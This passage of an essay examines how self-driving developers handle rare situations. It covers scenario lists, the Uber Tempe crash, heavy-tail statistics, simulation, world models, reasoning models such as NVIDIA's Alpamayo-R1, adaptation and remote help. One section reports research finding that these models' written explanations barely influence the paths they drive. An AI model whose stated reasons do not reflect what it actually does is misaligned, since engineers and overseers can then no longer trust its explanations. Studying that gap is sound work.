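These are Mobileye's own claims about its products, and it gives no figures for how many weaknesses the tools have found, how many of them retraining removed, or whether cars crash less as a result. Mobileye also says that Meteor does not target "black swan" events, which it defines as combinations of rare conditions that are practically unrepeatable. This is a sensible use of a training budget, since a developer can hardly collect examples of something that happens once, but it leaves out some of the events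 that critics of lists worry about most. How much this matters depends on how much of the total risk comes from those events.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

A more awkward objection for supporters of lists is that developers can leave out something ordinary. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was driving itself, with a human operator at the wheel. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the accident report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the sequence of events almost to the tenth of a second.

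The car was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, the label switched several times between "vehicle" and "other", then changed to "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It predicted that an "other" object would stay still, and that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. It therefore never recognised that she was walking across the road.

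The software detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to hold back hard braking for one second after detecting an emergency, to guard against false alarms. By then, the car could no longer avoid the woman within its braking limit, so it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually. The operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

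The design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. If the software had consistently labelled the woman a pedestrian, it might still have predicted her path from her movement, but it would not have treated crossing the road as one of her likely goals. The wrong prediction therefore seems to have required only the combination of an unmarked crossing place and a label that kept changing, probably because of the bicycle. Pairwise tests are good at catching such failures, but only if someone has listed both "no crosswalk" and "person pushing a bicycle".

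Uber had also narrowed its operational design domain considerably. The car was on an 11.2-mile loop that the company had mapped in advance and its test cars had driven about 50,000 times. Uber capped the speed at 45 mph and did not test in heavy rain or on accumulated snow. These limits kept the car away from bad weather and unfamiliar roads, but it could still encounter people crossing the road.

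Supporters of lists can reply that Uber had not properly tried their method. The NTSB wrote that midblock crossings in cities "should be an anticipated safety risk", and Uber's staff had anticipated them. The company used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. Yet nobody had made sure that the software could deal with jaywalkers, and the division had no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan.

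Fixing the omission was fairly simple. Uber added crossing the road midblock to the software's possible goals for a pedestrian, and had the software keep an object's past positions when its label changed. When Uber simulated the crash, the revised software recognised the woman as a pedestrian at 88 m and started braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, which prevented the collision. The simulation is good evidence about this crash but much weaker evidence about future ones, because Uber ran the test itself and its engineers already knew the crash in detail.

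Volvo had fitted the car with automatic emergency braking, which did not depend on predicting the woman's goals. Uber switched it off whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking system avoided hitting her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

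The reply is convincing for Tempe, because the missing entry was widely known inside the company. But it is easy to make after a crash, when everyone knows which entry was missing. The software also discarded past positions, a problem that would not appear in any catalogue of road events. Engineers would have had to find it by examining the system itself, as ISO 34502 now recommends. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors, so better analysis of the software was only one of several things that could have saved the woman's life.

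Much the same reply applies to the rolling road block. Any Highway Patrol officer could have described one to Waymo's engineers, who would then have needed to ask what else police do on freeways.

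## The argument that no list can be complete

A developer could interview police officers, then road crews, firefighters and crossing guards, and add entries to its catalogue after every conversation. Critics of lists think the new entries would never run out. Koopman made the best-known version of this argument in a 2018 paper, *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling*, which he summarised in a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018). He restated it in 2026. It has four premises:

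1. Situations on the road combine without practical limit.
2. The world keeps changing, so new kinds of situation appear after any list is finished.
3. Many kinds are so rare that a developer is unlikely to meet them in testing.
4. Together, these rare kinds are common enough to matter.

If all four hold, a company that drives until something fails, fixes it and drives on will reach a point where more testing hardly improves safety. In his summary, Koopman writes more cautiously that a heavy tail of surprises "could make it impossible" to reach acceptable safety this way. In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare kinds of event together still account for a large share of the total probability, however many kinds have already occurred.

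The claim about combinations is easy to accept. Koopman once saw a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road, and might have driven between them, but he slowed down because something seemed odd. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash too thin for him to see. A person, a dog and a leash are all ordinary, but it is hard to imagine an engineer listing that arrangement.

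Koopman shows how a large sample can miss what matters by imagining someone estimating lottery payouts from a million Powerball tickets. The sample might well include one $50,000 prize, but it probably wouldn't include a $1 million prize or the jackpot. He compares those missing prizes to severe crashes, which are very rare per mile but matter most. Whether rare situations on the road are significant in total is harder to establish.

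In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, the engineer Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, argues that developers cannot model every possibility, so failures are very hard to predict. One of her examples is a crash in March 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. The software had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of a normal bus, and it rejected correct lidar readings. She also warns that unchanged software gets worse at its job if a fleet moves to a city with different buses, or if new kinds of bicycle and scooter appear on the streets it already uses.

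Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, calls the habit of collecting more data for each gap "finger-in-the-dyke engineering". She argues that people can infer where a lane marking runs under snow, but that machine learning can't reason from context in this way. Heavy Duty Trucking reports another of her examples, a stop sign that looks different to an automated vehicle when it has half an inch of snow on it. Like any edge case, a snowy stop sign is a problem only for a car that fails to recognise it, and these examples are several years old, so they are poor evidence of what current models can't do.

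### Two worlds with equally frequent surprises

A calculation shows why the shape of the tail matters. It adapts an example from *Software Risk and Autonomy*, Koopman's (2018) slides for a NASA workshop, with all distances divided by ten. A "surprise" is a situation that the car mishandles because nobody prepared the car for it. The calculation compares two imagined worlds. In both, a car meets a surprise every 100,000 miles, and the developer tests for 100 million miles before making any repairs.

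| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Each kind occurs once per | 10 million miles | 10 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Kinds seen during the test | Practically all 100 | About 995 |
| Share of future surprises that repairs remove | Nearly all | About 1% |

If a kind of surprise occurs m times on average in a test of this length, the chance that it never occurs is e⁻ᵐ. In world A, m is 10, so the developer has about a 0.005% chance of missing any given kind. In world B, m is 0.01, so the chance is 99%. The developer in world B sees about 995 of the 100,000 kinds and repairs them all. Its cars then meet a surprise every 101,000 miles instead of every 100,000.

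The calculation assumes that every repair works. It also assumes, unrealistically, that all kinds of surprise are equally common. A mixture of the two worlds can mislead a developer more than either one. Suppose half the surprises come from 50 kinds like those in world A, and half from 50,000 kinds like those in world B. After the first 100 million miles and a round of repairs, the distance between surprises doubles to about 202,000 miles. Another 100 million miles and a second round of repairs raise it only to about 204,000. The developer could learn very little from the success of the first round about how much the second would help.

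A large fleet could still make progress in World B. A fleet of 20,000 cars, the size Waymo reportedly plans to reach, would cover a billion miles a year if each car drove 50,000 miles. If engineers made a repair after each new surprise, the rate of surprises would halve in about seven years. By then the cars would have met about 50,000 kinds of surprise on public roads.

### How a developer could tell which world it is in

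A developer doesn't know how many kinds of surprise exist, but it can estimate how much of the tail it has missed. Alan Turing and Irving Good worked on this problem at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The result, the Good-Turing estimate, is simple:

unseen share ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of surprises

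The unseen share is the probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind. The formula works because any surprise that is the only one of its kind in the record would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The share of such surprises in the record is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new too.

After 100 million miles in world A, almost every kind of surprise has occurred several times. The expected number of kinds seen exactly once is 0.05, so the estimate is practically zero. In world B, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only ones of their kind, so the estimate is 99%. Both estimates are correct. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the method's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.62 divided by the number of observations, which for 1,000 surprises means a typical error of at most about 2.5 percentage points.

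The developer could tell which world it was in after 10 million miles, well before the full 100 million. By then it would have recorded about 100 surprises. In world A, about 37 of them would be the only ones of their kind, compared with practically all 100 in world B. After 1 million miles, the developer couldn't yet tell, because it would have recorded only about ten surprises, and nearly all of them would differ from one another in either world.

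Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, ask instead when a developer can stop collecting data. They treat this as the coupon collector's problem, named after people who keep buying packets until they have every picture in a set. To be 95% sure of having encountered every kind of surprise, a developer would need to drive about 76 million miles in world A and 145 billion in world B.

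A real developer can't know how many types of scene are missing, so Hauer and colleagues add one imaginary type to those the developer has already seen and give it a probability. They then repeatedly simulate random draws to find how many it takes to collect every type. In one of their examples, with 45 types of motorway scene and an imaginary type that makes up 1 scene in 10,000, they need 46,561 scenes to be 99% certain of having collected them all. A simpler calculation gives a similar figure, since the chance of missing such a type 46,052 times in a row is 1%. A developer with 50,000 scenes and no sign of a new type could stop looking for types that common. If it also cared about types that make up 1 scene in 100,000, it would have to keep driving until it had 512,982 scenes.

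This rules out a single common omission but not many rare ones. If 10,000 unlisted types each made up one scene in a million, each would be far too rare for the 1-in-10,000 test, but together they would account for 1% of all scenes. A careful developer would still notice, because about 490 of these types would have turned up among its 50,000 scenes, nearly all just once, and the Good-Turing estimate would put the unseen share at about 1%. Using the two methods together therefore makes sense.

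Both methods assume that observations are independent and that future driving will resemble past driving. Hauer and colleagues warn that collecting more data in flat country is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains. Surprises also come in clusters. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, by Koopman and his co-authors, lists floods, wildfires, Halloween costumes and clock changes, all of which can affect many cars at once. If 200 cars meet the same flood in one night, the record contains 200 surprises of one kind and no kind seen only once, so the unseen share appears smaller than it is. The developer could correct for this by counting each storm or holiday as one observation, but could do little about kinds of surprise that don't exist yet.

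### What counts as one kind

Both estimates also depend on how finely the developer divides surprises into kinds. If the developer sorts the 100,000 kinds in world B into 100 groups of 1,000, each group occurs once per 10 million miles. The developer then sees practically every group during its test, and the Good-Turing estimate drops to zero. This regrouping makes world B look the same as world A on paper, although the road and the car have not changed.

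Grouping 1,000 kinds of situation together is legitimate only if one repair fixes them all. "Flooded road" can count as one kind for a car that detects water of any depth, but not for a car that learned to recognise a particular flooded underpass. To check a grouping, the developer has to repair the software for one member of the group and test it on others, because looking at the scenes can't settle the question.

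Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) show in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* that the number of scenes needed depends heavily on how finely they are divided into categories. They used a neural network to sort three-second scenes from drone recordings of German motorways. They then applied the coupon-collector method, assuming an imaginary category that makes up 1 scene in 1,000 and requiring 95% certainty. The method required 3,853 scenes for 64 categories, 29,986 for 128 and 35,773 for 253. Their training set of 9,841 scenes would therefore be ample for 64 categories but far too small for 128.

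This contradicts Hauer and colleagues, who found that the number of types made little difference, probably because three of the four distributions they used were invented and most had no very rare types. Dividing real scenes more finely creates categories rarer than the imaginary one, and these determine how much data the method requires. When Roßberg and colleagues made the imaginary category much rarer, at 1 scene in 100,000, all three divisions needed about 300,000 scenes. Their figures are approximate because they ran 100,000 simulations, while trillions were needed under their formula.

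Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, find the same sensitivity outside driving. When they split 14 activities recorded by body-worn sensors into 78 states, by sensor tilt and intensity of movement, the share of poorly covered states rose. They also count a state as covered only once it has a minimum number of examples, such as five. This usefully corrects the calculation above, because one example may not be enough for a repair. With a minimum of five, about 3 of the 100 kinds even in world A would still be poorly covered after 100 million miles.

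Engineers can instead describe scenes with tags chosen in advance and check how well the collected scenes cover the operational design domain. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) addresses this problem. Roßberg and colleagues object that tags cannot reveal a scenario that no tag describes. Their own recordings have a similar limit. They contain only the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles, so a student in a stop-sign T-shirt would not appear in them.

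### Making rare events happen more often

Rarity also makes it harder to train a driving system. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022; published in *Nature Communications* in 2024), Liu and Feng argue that the scarcity of dangerous events underlies problems in perception, prediction, decision-making and validation. A neural network that learns from ordinary driving gets very few examples of these events, and random variation in the rest of the data can outweigh their effect.

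They propose concentrating on the informative events. They prove that if uninformative events contribute nothing to an average, leaving them out does not change the expected result and cannot increase its random error. Accelerated testing uses the same idea. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues train the simulated traffic around a test car to behave dangerously at critical moments, then correct the results for how unlikely that behaviour is on real roads.

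Suppose drivers cut in dangerously close once every 100,000 miles. A simulator makes them do it a thousand times as often, once every 100 miles, and counts each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. A million simulated miles then include 10,000 cut-ins. If 200 of them end in a crash, the weighted total is 0.2, so the estimate for real roads is one such crash every 5 million miles. At the real rate, the same million miles would include about ten cut-ins and probably no crash.

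The method can only multiply the probability of events that the simulator can already produce. If the simulated patrol cars never weave across lanes, their probability of holding a rolling road block is zero, and multiplying it by a thousand leaves it at zero. The correction also requires a good estimate of how often the event happens on real roads. If dangerous cut-ins actually occur every 50,000 miles, the true crash rate in the example is twice the estimate. Nobody has a reliable frequency for the rarest events.

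Mcity (2019), a vehicle research centre at the University of Michigan, proposes a safety test that uses accelerated evaluation for the scenarios behind the most common crashes and separate tests for corner cases.

Simulators can cover more situations than they do now. Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues (2026) note in *Dash2Sim* that most rely on recordings from a few cities or on rare scenes written by hand. They turned ordinary dashcam videos into 4,244 simulated scenes of roadworks in 17 American cities. Test engineers don't have to invent these layouts, but a driver must have filmed them first.

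A simulator that contains cyclists, fog and parked lorries can combine them in ways its engineers never considered, and some of those combinations may make the car fail. The claim in Koopman's 2018 slides that simulation "only tests things you have thought of" is therefore too strong. But a simulator can only combine the things it contains, so one without leashes can't add the dog's leash.

### From an unfinished list to an unsafe car

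The argument is convincing about lists of individual situations, which will always have gaps. A forum essay, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, draws the stronger conclusion that "long tails cannot be handled by iterative improvement", and uses self-driving cars as an example. World A is a counterexample as long as repairs work, because its hundred kinds of surprise are each rare and ordinary testing finds practically all of them. Iterative improvement can still work when new kinds appear. A fleet that drives a billion miles a year would meet a new kind that occurred once per 10 million miles after about four days on average. Its list would never be complete, but each such kind would be missing only briefly. For a new kind that occurred once per 10 billion miles, the average wait would be ten years.

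The amount of harm also depends on how often surprises lead to injuries. If a car met one surprise every 100,000 miles, it would injure someone every million miles if one surprise in ten caused an injury, and every billion miles if one in 10,000 did. The four premises are compatible with either figure. A developer whose cars usually stop safely when they meet something strange could tolerate many rare surprises, while one whose cars meet far fewer but handle them badly might have to keep its cars off the road.

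Developers also have fewer kinds of situation to handle separately if one response covers many of them. Koopman did not need to know about the leash, because slowing down for an odd scene was enough. An industry interviewee in Tech Brew (2026) similarly hopes to equip vehicles to navigate situations they have never encountered. In his 2018 summary, Koopman expects that generalising from recorded driving to whole classes of unusual situation will help, and he wants vehicles to detect when they encounter something unexpected. He objects to waiting for each failure and then fixing it, so someone could accept his whole argument and still write a scenario catalogue.

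### The counts that developers have not released

Developers probably have the data to investigate whether real roads are more like world A or world B. Hauer and colleagues write that manufacturers and suppliers usually keep databases of real drives that include the frequency of each type of scenario. But no robotaxi company appears to have published how many kinds of surprise its cars have met, or how often each kind happened again.

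Without those counts, the heavy tail is an informed expectation. In 2018, Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" in his slides. In 2026, he expected a heavy tail but said only that it "might be" too heavy for developers to catch enough rare events.

Banerjee, Jha and colleagues studied reports that companies had to file in California, covering 1,116,605 automated test miles between 2014 and 2017. The reports contain 42 accidents and 5,328 disengagements, occasions when the car stopped driving itself or the test driver took over. That is about one disengagement every 210 miles for early prototypes, but this total does not show how much of the tail remained unseen. Waymo has released a set of 4,021 long-tail scenes, which Ghosh and colleagues include in their survey of driving data. Because the company selected them for being unusual, the set can't be used to work out how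 often such scenes occur. The German motorway data can't show how often lane changes occur either, because Roßberg and colleagues balanced it to contain about equal numbers of left lane changes, right lane changes and scenes without a lane change.

A company could settle much of this by publishing a short table of how many kinds of surprise its cars had met once, twice, three times and so on, along with the miles driven and the rule for counting two surprises as the same kind. It would not have to describe any incident or reveal how its software works.

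## The case for systems that generalise or adapt

A driver who has never met a rolling road block can usually work out that overtaking the patrol car would defeat its purpose, because she knows what police do and why. Engineers who favour generalisation want driving software to do the same. Gaps in a scenario catalogue would then matter much less, since one piece of understanding would cover many unlisted situations.

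In *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems*, a review of research on language models in driving, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue that developers can neither record enough rare events nor list them all for a simulator, so more data alone will not solve the problem. They also think that current models mostly match patterns, which works for scenes like those in training and fails elsewhere. A system that could reason would act sensibly "without direct experiential precedent". If a ball rolled into the street, the system would infer that a child might follow, and would slow down before any child appeared.

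In another of their examples, a traffic officer signals a car to stop while the light is green. The system has to rank the officer above the light, and the light above the map. Recognising the officer's gesture may be hard, but an engineer could write the ranking into a rule-based planner in a few lines of code. The ball and the child are also a stock example, so a language model's training text may well include it. A fair test of reasoning would need a situation that nobody had written about. Yu and colleagues class rare situations as largely unsolved. They warn that language models sometimes describe objects that aren't there and can answer the same question in different ways, whereas a car should respond consistently to the same scene.

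### Learning from very large driving records

One way to make a driving system generalise is to train an end-to-end model on far more recorded driving. Enough recordings will include most ordinary combinations of road, weather and traffic, and most new scenes will fall somewhere between those examples.

Filling in between examples is much easier than going beyond them. Suppose a car brakes at 5 m/s², so that it needs v²/10 metres to stop from a speed of v metres per second. A model has two examples, 10 m from 10 m/s and 40 m from 20 m/s, and fits a straight line to them:

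distance = 3v − 20

Between the two speeds, the line is off by at most 2.5 m. At 30 m/s it gives 70 m, but the car needs 90 m. The correct formula and the straight line both fit the two examples perfectly, so a test at those speeds could not show which one the model had learned. When people say a model should learn why things happen, they mean something like learning the formula.

A driving model has millions of input values instead of one, and engineers often can't tell whether a new scene lies between the training examples, like Koopman's damp road, or beyond them, like his flooded one.

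Small errors can also accumulate. If the model steers slightly wide, the car reaches a position that human drivers seldom occupied, so the recordings contain few examples of how to recover. The next error is then likely to be larger. Comparing the model's plan with a recording hides this problem, because each comparison starts from the human driver's position. Only a closed-loop test, in which the car's actions change what happens next, lets the errors build up.

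Supporters of larger datasets can rightly reply that an example at 30 m/s would fix the stopping distances. Adding examples works for any gap common enough to turn up in the recordings, but much less well for the rarest events. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), a paper from the chip company NVIDIA, describes end-to-end models as still fragile in rare and dangerous situations, where they have few human examples to copy. NVIDIA has an interest in making this claim because the paper presents the company's own alternative.

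### Adding written reasoning

That alternative, also called Alpamayo-R1, is a vision-language-action model. It takes in recent images from several cameras, a record of the car's motion and, optionally, text such as a navigation instruction. It converts each image into tokens, the units that a language model processes. A 448-by-280-pixel image becomes 160 tokens.

A language model called Cosmos-Reason then writes a short explanation, one token at a time. It might write that the car should move to the left because a stopped truck blocks the right side. A separate network, the action expert, produces the path as 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. Each pair gives an acceleration and a curvature, which is how sharply the car turns. Simple equations of motion turn these into positions. For speed, the equation is:

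new speed = old speed + 0.1 × acceleration

The action expert starts from random numbers and turns them into a path in several steps. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) gives the training method, which is called flow matching. For each example, the training program mixes the human driver's real value, a, with a random number, ε:

z = (1 − t)·ε + t·a

Here t is a random fraction between 0 and 1. The network receives z and t and learns to output a − ε, the direction from the random number ε to the human's action a. If the human braked at 3 m/s², a is −3. With ε at 1 and t at 0.25, z is 0 and the correct output is −4. Moving at that rate for the remaining three-quarters of the way takes z from 0 to −3, the human's action. In the car, the network starts from a random number and changes it in small steps, following its own output at each step.

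Different random starts can lead to different paths. This is useful when a driver could pass an obstacle on either side, because a network that learned only the average of the two paths would steer towards the obstacle.

NVIDIA first trained Cosmos-Reason on 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video, then added 100,000 driving samples that mark the important objects and the reasons for the next action. The broader training is meant to supply knowledge that driving recordings lack. A recording of ordinary traffic is unlikely to show why nobody should drive over a fire hose, but text and pictures about firefighting might.

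The next stage teaches the model to link causes to decisions. People and automated tools pick video clips in which the driver makes a clear decision, mark the moment of the decision, and record only causes that were visible before it, so the model does not learn to explain a decision by later events, such as braking for a pedestrian who had not yet appeared. In the final stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model for good explanations, as judged by a larger model, for good paths, and for explanations that match the paths.

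NVIDIA's labels for the driver's decision come from a fixed list of 15. Seven concern speed, such as yielding or following the vehicle ahead, and eight concern steering, such as changing lane or pulling over. The causes have no fixed list. Limiting the decisions but not the causes is sensible, because a car can do far fewer things than can happen to it. The list of decisions may still have gaps, since it has no entry for reversing, which a car might need to do in a blocked street.

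In NVIDIA's own closed-loop simulations, Alpamayo-R1 had 25% fewer close encounters than a version that produced only a path. NVIDIA also reports a delay of 99 milliseconds in road tests. A car at 65 mph travels just under 3 m in that time. Yu and colleagues regard the slowness of language models as an unresolved problem for driving, and this result partly addresses their concern.

### Whether the written reasons steer the car

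The argument for this design assumes that the model's reasoning affects what the car does. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes the path as correctly reflecting the reasoning. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four models, including Alpamayo-R1 and its successor, Alpamayo 1.5.

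They kept the camera images the same and edited the explanation. A sentence about moving left because of a truck on the right became one about moving right because of a truck on the left. Other edits replaced the decision with one from a different scene, or replaced the text with meaningless filler. Since any change of wording might shift the path a little, they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

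effect of meaning = shift after altered text − shift after paraphrase

Changing the meaning of the explanation moved the path only slightly compared with blanking out the cameras. The researchers also edited the images to erase the object named as the reason in a model's explanation, such as a pedestrian, and ran the model again to see whether its explanation and path changed. They conclude that the explanations are only weakly connected to the driving.

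The design of the Alpamayo models may partly explain this. The action expert has access to the language model's internal results for both the images and the written sentence, so it can work out a path largely from the images. General knowledge could still influence the path through those internal results rather than through the sentence. A sensible explanation is therefore poor evidence that the car acted for that reason. An engineer who read "yielding to the police car" in a log could not assume that the car would yield to the next one. The experiment doesn't show, however, that the models drive badly or that their broader training is useless.

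Even a car that reasoned perfectly would sometimes need a measurement, as at the snowy bridge. Yu and colleagues make a similar point about a sharp turn on a slippery surface, where the car must estimate its grip before it can choose a safe speed.

### Generating the rare scenes

Developers can also try to generate the missing examples with a world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop, given what has happened so far and what the car does next. NVIDIA, the Chinese carmaker XPeng and Waymo have all built world models for driving. A conventional simulator built from recordings is accurate where the cameras have been but less accurate for viewpoints and objects they never captured. A world model can fill these in from what it has learned about other scenes.

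*M4World* (Cheng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that generates video for all of a car's cameras, with matching lidar readings, a short stretch at a time. An engineer supplies a map, the car's path and a box for each object, which sets the object's position and size. Each box also has a category, a picture and a written description, so the engineer can specify what the object looks like.

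Each stretch builds on the one before, so errors can accumulate here as well. Cheng and colleagues counter this by training the model on its own output, including sequences of 600 frames, instead of giving it only real video to continue. Their system can keep a scene stable for a minute, but it produces only 2.3 frames a second at medium resolution on eight powerful processors, whereas the recordings have ten frames a second.

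The researchers tested the method on a truck that carries large trees. From behind, branches hide almost the whole vehicle. Hundreds of thousands of hours of driving contained fewer than five clips of such a truck. The researchers adapted their world model to those clips, mixing them equally with ordinary driving so that the model would keep its general abilities. They then generated 500 artificial ten-second clips.

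A detection system trained on 50,000 real clips found 1.0% of the tree-hauling trucks in the test images. After the researchers added the 500 artificial clips to its training, it found 69.7%. Its accuracy on ordinary objects hardly changed (66.7% before, 66.8% after).

The score rose from one to 69, which is a large improvement, but the test set contained only 99 marked examples. Few clips of these trucks exist, so the examples probably show very few different vehicles. The comparison also does not show how much the detector would have gained from simply repeating the few real clips many times in its training. The researchers tested only detection, so the result does not show that a car would follow such a truck at a safe distance.

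Somebody also had to choose the truck. People, not the world model, noticed that detectors miss vehicles covered in branches, and they described the problem and supplied examples. For other rare objects, an engineer can skip the real clips by editing a single image, for instance by replacing a bus with a cement mixer, and letting the model generate what follows. This makes it much easier to turn each entry on a list into training data, but someone still has to put the entry on the list. Cheng and colleagues call for broader taxonomies of rare events, which are also lists.

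World models can have a different use, as part of the driving system itself. *UniUGP* (2025), from ByteDance's research team, combines written reasoning, a planned path and generated video of the next few moments in one model. The idea is that a network has to learn something about causes in order to predict what the cameras will show, and it can learn this from ordinary driving video without written labels. The final stage of training minimises a weighted total of the errors:

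total error = 0.3 × text error + 0.5 × path error + 0.2 × video error

The video part mainly improves what the rest of the model learns, so the car can switch it off to save computing time. Predicting video well doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the right causes, because a wrong model can still fit the data. For example, a straight line can fit two stopping distances even though stopping distance doesn't rise in a straight line with speed.

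### Rare scenes from ordinary dashcams

*OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen et al., 2026) creates training examples from real rare events, so engineers don't have to invent them. Drivers' dashcams record many unusual events, but only from the front, while models such as Alpamayo-R1 take several views as input. OpenLongTail estimates how the filming car moved and then generates the missing side and rear views to complete each example.

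To measure the benefit, Liu and colleagues trained Alpamayo-R1 further on different datasets and ran it in AlpaSim, a closed-loop simulator from NVIDIA. For the datasets with generated views, they kept the front view from multi-camera recordings and generated the side views, so that they could compare the results with those from the real side views.

| Additional training for Alpamayo-R1 | AlpaSim score (higher is better) | Collision rate |
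|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random trajectories | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random trajectories and rare scenes with real side views | 0.764 | 0.0% |
| Random trajectories and rare scenes with generated side views | 0.748 | 0.0% |
| As above, plus rare scenes from Waymo with generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

The generated views were almost as useful as real ones, which supports the method's main claim. Liu and colleagues also emphasise the rise from 0.534 to 0.748, but about 85% of that rise came from additional training on random trajectories, which they had not selected for being rare. This training may have helped mainly by getting the model used to the cameras or the simulator.

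The test was also smaller than it appears. Liu and colleagues mention 53 events, but the scores and collision rates in their results fit only 18: eight complex intersections, six uncommon vehicles, two scenes with cyclists and two work zones. On that count, the rare scenes reduced collisions from two to none. A model that crashed in 10% of such events would still have a 15% chance of avoiding a crash in all 18.

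Adding Waymo's scenes raised the scores for cyclists, work zones and uncommon vehicles but lowered the score at complex intersections, where one collision returned. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the content of the data, since NVIDIA's rare scenes included 62 in which a worker or police officer directed traffic and Waymo's included none. If they are right, the model still depended on examples of the particular kind of scene it would face, which weakens the hope that a reasoning model needs no precedent. The model's collision rate of 58.8% before any additional training also weakens that hope, because NVIDIA had designed it to reason about rare situations.

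More data helped a great deal in both experiments, which also counts against the strongest form of Yu and colleagues' argument. They are right that nobody can collect every rare event, but a developer who can easily turn a few examples into many has less need to.

### Changing behaviour on the road

All these methods improve a model before it drives. DARPA's SAIL-ON programme (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) funded research on systems that adjust while they are working. This is the open-world adaptation that Holder and colleagues describe.

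An icy road shows how a car might detect, characterise and accommodate a change. The car brakes and should slow at 4 m/s², but its sensors measure only 2 m/s². One odd reading could come from a bump, so the software waits for several in a row before it treats the difference as real. It then looks for the cause. If the wheels are turning too slowly for the car's speed, the road is slippery; otherwise, the brakes are probably at fault. To accommodate the ice, the software changes the braking figure in its safety formula from 4 to 2, which lengthens the minimum following distance. Finally, it updates its stored estimate for the rest of the icy stretch and checks whether grip returns.

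Software can adapt to a change in grip because engineers foresaw that grip could change and gave the software a number to adjust. It has no such number for a rolling road block, so the car would have to form a new rule about patrol cars from a single encounter, and it could not safely learn by trial and error. A program that plays a game can lose a few rounds while it learns that the rules have changed, but a car's first mistake may injure someone.

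False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose a fleet drives a billion miles a year and meets a genuine surprise every 100,000 miles, or 10,000 times a year. If its software also wrongly detected a change in the world every 1,000 miles, it would have a million false alarms a year. About 99% of its adjustments would then be responses to false alarms, and some of them would make the cars drive worse.

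Certifying a car that rewrites its own driving rules is harder still, because a safety case relies on tests of particular software and the car no longer runs the software that the developer tested. A fleet of 4,488 cars that each learned separately could soon be running 4,488 different versions. After a crash, investigators would need to recover the exact state of that car's software when it crashed, and a repair that worked on one car might fail on another.

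No robotaxi company appears to let its cars rewrite their own driving rules on the road. The companies retrain the software centrally instead, so every car gets the same tested version.

A developer could make on-road learning easier to certify by fixing its limits in advance. Hand-written checks could reject any path that broke a safety rule, and the software could be allowed to lower its estimate of grip but not raise it above a tested value. An assessor would then examine the limits instead of every possible adjustment. This suits quantities such as grip, where a lower estimate is usually safer, but it suits learned behaviour less well, because a car that had learned to stop for every flashing light would be dangerous on a freeway.

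## The case for stopping and asking a person

A car that has never encountered a rolling road block could slow down, stay behind the patrol car and ask a person what is going on. It would have to notice that something was odd and be able to wait safely for an answer, but it would not need a stored description of road blocks or an understanding of what police do. The same response would work for a parade, a burst water main or a dog on a leash too thin to see. If this works, the number of different rare situations matters much less.

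Human drivers often handle new situations similarly, as Koopman did when he slowed down for the dog. He thinks machine learning lacks the common sense to work out what is wrong in such a scene, and that robotaxi companies in effect conceded this when they turned to remote assistants. He believes robotaxis are viable without such help only under very restricted conditions.

The companies describe the arrangement differently. Seven of them answered questions from US senator Edward Markey in early 2026. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, wrote that a truck should stay safe even if nobody answers its request for help, because it would then pull off the freeway or make another safe manoeuvre. Tesla wrote that its system should handle both common and uncommon situations without help. Koopman and the companies could both be right if a vehicle needs help to finish its trip but not to stay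 safe.

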